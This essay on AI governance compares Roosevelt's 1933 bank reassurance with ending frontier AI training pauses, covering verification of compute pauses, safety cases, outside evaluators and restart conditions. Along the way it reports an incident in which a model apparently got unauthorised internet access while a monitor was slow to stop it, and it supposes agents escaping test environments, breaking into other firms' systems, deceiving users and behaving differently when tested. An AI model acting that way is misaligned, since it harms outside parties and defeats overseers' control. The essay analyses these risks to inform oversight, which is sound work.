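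*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, says that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. The Associated Press and Axios reports from the same day mention only the training delay, so the extent of the release pause is less certain.

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay would therefore use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China, provided nothing else at Anthropic advanced in the meantime. If METR is right about the doubling, Anthropic would also give up about as much progress on such tasks as it made in twelve weeks a year earlier. Both comparisons probably overstate the loss, because researchers can keep improving existing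 models during a delay in pretraining, and OpenAI's figures show how quickly computing power is put to other uses.

#### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also said it would, as an experiment, wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei described this as a small first step towards a speed limit on full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

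A fixed wait matters little while development is slow. If each new model took 26 weeks to build, a two-week wait would add about 8 per cent to the cycle. If AI help cut the build time to two weeks, the same wait would double the cycle to four. The wait therefore limits development only if the danger Amodei fears begins to appear. It also depends on Anthropic's judgement of which models advance the frontier, and it ends after 14 days whatever the company has learned about the model.

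The January decision, by contrast, depends on what Anthropic finds. But the company set the standard and will decide whether it has met it, and the reports of the announcement mention no outside body that must approve. Amodei's proposals for legislation go further. He wants government agencies or licensed third parties to carry out mandatory tests, and regulators to have the power to block training as well as release. Anthropic could have offered a voluntary version of that check for January, for example by promising not to start if its evaluators objected.

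### Self-interest and the limits of outside access

Many critics thought the calls for caution were self-serving. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that some saw the September essay as "a marketing ploy" before Anthropic's public share sale, while others complained that the plan was nowhere near enough. He also quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called it an attempt to curb China's AI development. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed to the tension between warning about the technology and raising money to build more of it.

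The timing is grounds for suspicion but doesn't settle whether Anthropic was sincere. A company that feared its products and one that wanted to look responsible could have published the same essay in September. The November delay is somewhat better evidence of sincerity because Anthropic lost time, and it came after the share sale had raised $81 billion. It also weakens Infobae's objection in September that Anthropic had agreed only to be watched and that any real slowing depended on others, since Anthropic has now briefly slowed one stage of its work on its own.

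The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported most of Amodei's proposals but doubted the checks. He wrote that the promise of employee-like access for evaluators had "not entirely survived contact with reality" because companies also have trade secrets to protect. He worried that a developer could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without being honest in them, and that tests might have no consequences. He also objected that Amodei gave no argument for his claim that the right choices could make the risks "very small". The objection carries some weight, since Amodei had written in September about how little anyone understands the models' inner workings.

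These critics chose to write, as Roosevelt's correspondents did, and they follow AI far more closely than most people, so their reactions cannot show whether public trust in either company rose or fell after the pauses.

### The rise in Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent to close at $106.45 on the day of the November announcement. Investors may have thought that the delay made a disastrous accident less likely, or that a company able to give up six weeks must be comfortably ahead. They may have hoped for regulation that would burden smaller rivals more than Anthropic. They may also have been reacting to an essay on limits to AI that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published that day.

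Silber could compare the jump of March 1933 with four months of daily prices, but Anthropic had been on the stock market only since 19 November, which left six earlier days of trading for comparison. Scripps News reports that the company reached a value of $2 trillion on its first day and had since settled at around $1.3 trillion, a fall of about a third. The rise of 15.9 per cent could therefore be partly a rebound, and the closing price alone cannot show how much of it, if any, was due to the delay.

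## What the 1933 address can and cannot offer to the ending of an AI pause

Near the end of his address, Roosevelt told listeners that their confidence mattered more to the financial system than currency or gold. For a solvent bank, this was almost literally true. Such a bank was in danger mainly because depositors thought it was, and the danger passed once they changed their minds and stopped withdrawing. Public confidence does not make an AI model safer in this way. If training has produced a model that deceives its users or looks for ways out of its test environment, it will keep doing so however calm people are.

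The bank from the earlier example could survive withdrawals by about 33 of its 100 depositors. If everyone who doubts the official assurance withdraws, the bank's survival depends on how many depositors believe the assurance. Belief would not change the risk from an AI model that has, to invent a figure, a one in a hundred chance of breaking out of its test environment in the next year.

| People out of 100 who believe the assurance | The bank | Chance that the model breaks out |
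|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 withdraw, and it fails | 1 in 100 |
| 80 | 20 withdraw, and it survives | 1 in 100 |

A speech that convinces 20 doubters saves the bank, but it doesn't change how dangerous the model is. It could even increase the harm. If 1,000 companies give a faulty model access to their systems, and it has a one in a hundred chance of damaging each of them, about ten will be harmed. If reassurance persuades another 4,000 companies to give it access, the number rises to about 50.

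Confidence could not remove all of the danger in 1933 either, since ruined farmers still could not repay their mortgages. Officials reviewed the banks hastily, but calm depositors and later government capital kept the weak ones going. A developer that restarts training after an equally hasty review has no comparable protection against its mistakes.

### Dangers that do depend on belief

A pause among rivals depends partly on each believing that the others are keeping to it. A government that suspects its rival of secretly training a better model has reason to resume its own training, and the rival then has reason to do the same. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a pause of about ten years. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that the plan is based on the assumption that the United States and China each want to pause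 only if they can verify that the other is pausing.

The incentives here differ from those in a bank run, despite the resemblance. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a depositor who can wait does better by waiting as long as the others wait too, whereas a government that is sure its rival has stopped may do better by cheating. Three of the paper's authors concede in Mint that states could be tempted to do this. They answer that the states will have to deal with each other repeatedly, under monitoring, so a cheat may lose more from the agreement's collapse than it gains at first. If so, reassurance can help hold a pause together, but only if it rests on monitoring that would expose a cheat. A speech that merely convinced each side of the other's good faith might make cheating more attractive.

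The authors propose a "hardwired pause", which would enforce the agreement through chips. Manufacturers would switch from making chips that can train new models to making chips suited only to running existing ones. They argue that the supply chain is narrow enough to control because one Dutch company makes all the most advanced machines for printing chips and depends on one German company for the mirrors. Fithian estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, which would be hard to disguise.

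The harder problem is the training chips that already exist. States would have to find and register most of them, then check that nobody used them for training until inference chips replaced them. Fithian says the tools for this are still being developed. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, inspectors would need at least one of several demanding measures, such as accounting for more than 95 per cent of the computation or wiping the chips' memory every few minutes. Its author knew of no prototype that met the required standards. Inspectors can check only the chips they monitor, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out, so they would miss secret data centres. A president who announced in 2026 that the other side was complying would have had little more to support his claim than the governors had to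 support theirs in February 1933.

Even an assurance that was true when given would eventually stop being true. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that an agreement holds only while each country has time to answer a secret advance, and that this time shrinks as computing power grows, even if everyone complies. Suppose a country that cheated would need twelve months to gain a decisive lead, and its rival would need four months to notice and six more to catch up. The rival can safely wait for evidence of cheating, because it needs only ten months to notice and catch up. If the first country's computing power doubles over a few years of pause, and this halves the time it would need to six months, the rival would be four months too slow, even though nobody has broken the agreement.

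A ban on making training chips would slow this process without stopping it, since training methods also become more efficient. *AI breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause* also argues that a pause that starts at a higher level of capability leaves less time to respond to a violator, because better models help people build their successors faster.

Fear of interrupted AI services could itself do harm. In June 2026 the American government withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable model because of security fears, according to *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staff member. A company that expected another interruption might rush its work onto a model with weaker safeguards. Reassurance would help in that case if someone had arranged a safe substitute. Nautilus also reports that failures in banking and other networks had increased fears of AI cyberattacks.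 If frightened customers began withdrawing their savings, the result would be an ordinary bank run, and a speech much like Roosevelt's would suit it, provided the central bank was ready to lend.

### What the public could check

On the Monday after the address, a depositor in a city with a Reserve Bank could test Roosevelt's promise by asking a reopened bank for cash. The public would have no similar test at the end of an AI pause, because training happens inside the company and a model that behaves well for customers this week may behave differently in another setting.

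Expert testing also has limits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes an AI system that paid testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours. They often got harmful output, but no tester got it on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to anyone, several people found, within five days, methods that worked on all ten.

Even when the tests are fair, a clean record cannot rule out rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in a proportion *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 1,000 clean runs, *p* could still be 0.003, because a model with that rate has about a one in 20 chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05) of producing such a record. At that rate, another 100,000 runs would include about 300 failures. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. OpenAI itself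 has recommended tracking whether models recognize that they are being tested, so developers cannot take this for granted.

People can more easily check a promise about procedure, such as the 30-minute limit OpenAI set in August for dealing with its most serious alerts. During the incident of 20 September, the monitoring system flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). The run continued for about two and a half more hours because an automatic stop that staff expected did not happen. If the alert was one of the most serious, OpenAI missed its target by a wide margin. Outsiders could work this out because the August promise set a specific time limit and OpenAI published the times of the incident.

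### Who would approve the restart

Late in September, during its second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether a training run should go ahead. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called such cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do not cover deployment, as The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes.

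*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing the safety of a training run. Once the safety case is complete, a different team member writes a dissent report looking for flaws in it, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new flaw later undermines the case, OpenAI must immediately start a plan to pause all the affected runs.

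OpenAI's guidelines are better than the procedure of March 1933 in at least one respect, because one doubtful reviewer is enough to stop a run. In 1933, a telephone call from Woodin was enough to overcome the San Francisco Reserve Bank's objection to reopening the Bank of America. A dissent report would also have let Awalt finish his objection.

However, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and developers have strong financial reasons to keep training. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, cites reports that Anthropic had committed at least $518 billion to computing over a decade, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable. The Treasury was under pressure to reopen the banks in 1933, but it did not own them.

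Outside assessors could make a company's judgement more believable. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may say how the removals affect its conclusions. Readers would therefore at least know that something was missing, unlike depositors reading about Woodin's licences. But the terms cover only seeing and publishing evidence, so assessors could object in public but could not stop a training run.

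Government approval would carry more authority, but people would need to know what it meant. In June, *What Should Be Done* complained that the administration was holding back new models without a published standard and that its staff had little expertise. Officials in 1933 also kept their formula for choosing banks secret, but they could support a bank they had approved by mistake. With a secret standard for AI, the public could not check the decision and would have no protection if it was wrong.

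Several alternatives were under discussion by the autumn. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety requirements. According to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body for early 2027. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests a government-run assessor might be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since only about five companies need assessing.

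### Compensation and causes

The implicit guarantee of 1933 protected depositors from the examiners' mistakes, but an AI restart has no similar guarantee. The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability for severe harm the part of current proposals that would give the other duties consequences, and the hardest to turn into a workable rule. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that it is hard to establish who is liable for harm when developers keep their safety measures and tests largely secret.

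Money could still back a limited promise. Suppose a developer promised to pay $100 million to any outside organization that its agents broke into. With a 1 per cent chance of one break-in a year, the promise would cost it $1 million a year on average, and with a 30 per cent chance, $30 million. Because the promise would cost a careless developer much more, making it would give the public evidence of the developer's care that a bare assurance does not. Such a promise works only for harms that money can repair. As the Common Dreams article points out, insurance and compensation funds depend on somebody being able to pay for the damage afterwards, which is not possible after a catastrophe.

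Roosevelt also had a cause he could explain, and his remedy followed from it. An AI developer can often explain how an agent got out, such as through a badly configured filter, and show that it has closed the gap. Explaining why the model tried to get out is much harder. Under OpenAI's guidelines, researchers should look for the root cause of serious misbehaviour by running controlled experiments on the training process. But on 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still acknowledged that "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research. For now, then, a developer ending a pause can say much more about how the model is contained than about the model itself.

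### Choosing the conditions for a restart

Finke examined eight international arrangements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found that none included criteria for ending the arrangement once it had achieved its purpose. Most of their exit clauses deal with a country that wants to leave early. For an AI agreement that limits the computing power used in training, Finke compares several conditions for raising the limit. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't show whether the danger has passed. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness is more closely related to the danger, but people can disagree about whether it has happened. A period without accidents is easy to observe, but it may only show that the restrictions are working.

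He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not then agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits for two years or end the agreement. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. He leaves the hardest question, the conditions for relaxing the limits, to the new organization, and in doing so is at least honest about the state of knowledge.

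The AI Futures Project proposes a simpler stopgap, in which companies might have to spend all their computing power on inference until the government has measures that allow training to resume. The hardwired pause could last longer, for a decade, but it would be slower to start because the chips have to be changed, and Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part.

A gradual restart has some appeal. In August OpenAI assessed individual workloads before letting them resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Roosevelt reopened the banks in stages by location, so officials learned little from the stages about which banks were sound. Stages that begin with smaller models could reveal problems before the largest run starts, but not a problem that appears only in the largest model.

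### Two example statements

A hypothetical developer might begin a pause with a statement like the first one below and end it with one like the second. Italics mark what an honest speaker in 2026 would have to leave blank.

**Opening the pause**

> This morning we stopped training our most capable model. Yesterday one of its agents entered another company's computer without permission, and we have told that company. Our released models are still available, and other developers have not stopped. We stopped because we do not know whether other agents have done the same. We know which faulty setting let this one out, but we do not know why the model tried to get out. We are now searching our records and will report what we find in two weeks, whether or not we are ready to restart. Before we restart, an outside team must try for 30 days to break out of the repaired system and fail. We do not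 have evidence that 30 days is long enough. The team received access at noon and has not checked anything yet. We do not promise that we have found every incident or that this model will ever be finished.

**Ending the pause**

> Tomorrow at nine we will restart training. We have replaced the faulty setting and cut the system off from the internet.
>
> We are restarting because the outside team found three ways out, checked our repairs itself, and then failed to get out for 30 days. *Gap: a defensible figure for the risk that remains.*
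>
> The first run will be a small one. If nobody answers a serious alarm within 30 minutes, the run will stop automatically, and we will publish every such stop within a week. The outside team will report next month.
>
> The team's report is public, including the objections of one member who thinks we should wait. *Gap: approval by a public authority with power to refuse.*
>
> Thirty days without an escape do not prove that the model is safe, and a more capable one may find a way out that nobody has thought of. We will pay for damage to other people's computers up to a stated limit. *Gap: any means of compensating for a catastrophe.*

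OpenAI's October restart, announced late and with unverified repairs, would have left larger gaps. Those gaps were avoidable, but the ones in italics mark what nobody yet knew or what no institution yet provided.

Frankness of this kind might be less of a problem for an AI developer than it was for the health agencies. The frank account that Petersen and colleagues tested made people less willing to be vaccinated, which could defeat the purpose of a vaccination campaign. A developer can restart training without anyone outside the company doing anything. It might lose customers or investors, but their caution would not make the model more dangerous.

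### The case against using 1933 at all

That same fact is a reason not to use the address at all. Roosevelt spoke because he needed millions of people to act in a particular way on Monday morning. A developer needs the public only to acquiesce, and a calming speech may achieve that without improving safety. It could also remove the pressure that makes a company spend money on safeguards. Roosevelt's promise was worth making even when he could not be sure of it, because belief helped make it true. A developer who makes an uncertain promise with the same confidence does not have that justification.

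The 1933 reassurance also worked partly because few people realized how hastily officials had chosen which banks to reopen. The address is famous because the outcome was good, so people who take it as a model may conclude that a warm manner and a hurried inspection are enough.

Aviation may be a better model, since passengers' confidence doesn't make a faulty aircraft any safer. But even there, competition can corrupt the assurance. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes that pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max, and argues that competition in AI is even stronger.

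These objections rule out using the address as a guide to when a pause should end or to how to persuade people that a model is safe. They are weaker against borrowing its form. Roosevelt told people what he had done, why, and what would happen next, and he admitted that some of them would lose money. A developer could learn to do the same from a modern manual, but the 1933 case is more useful in one respect: historians have since used the files to compare each promise with what officials knew when Roosevelt made it. An AI developer could make that comparison possible much sooner by publishing its statement and giving its assessors the evidence behind it on the same day.
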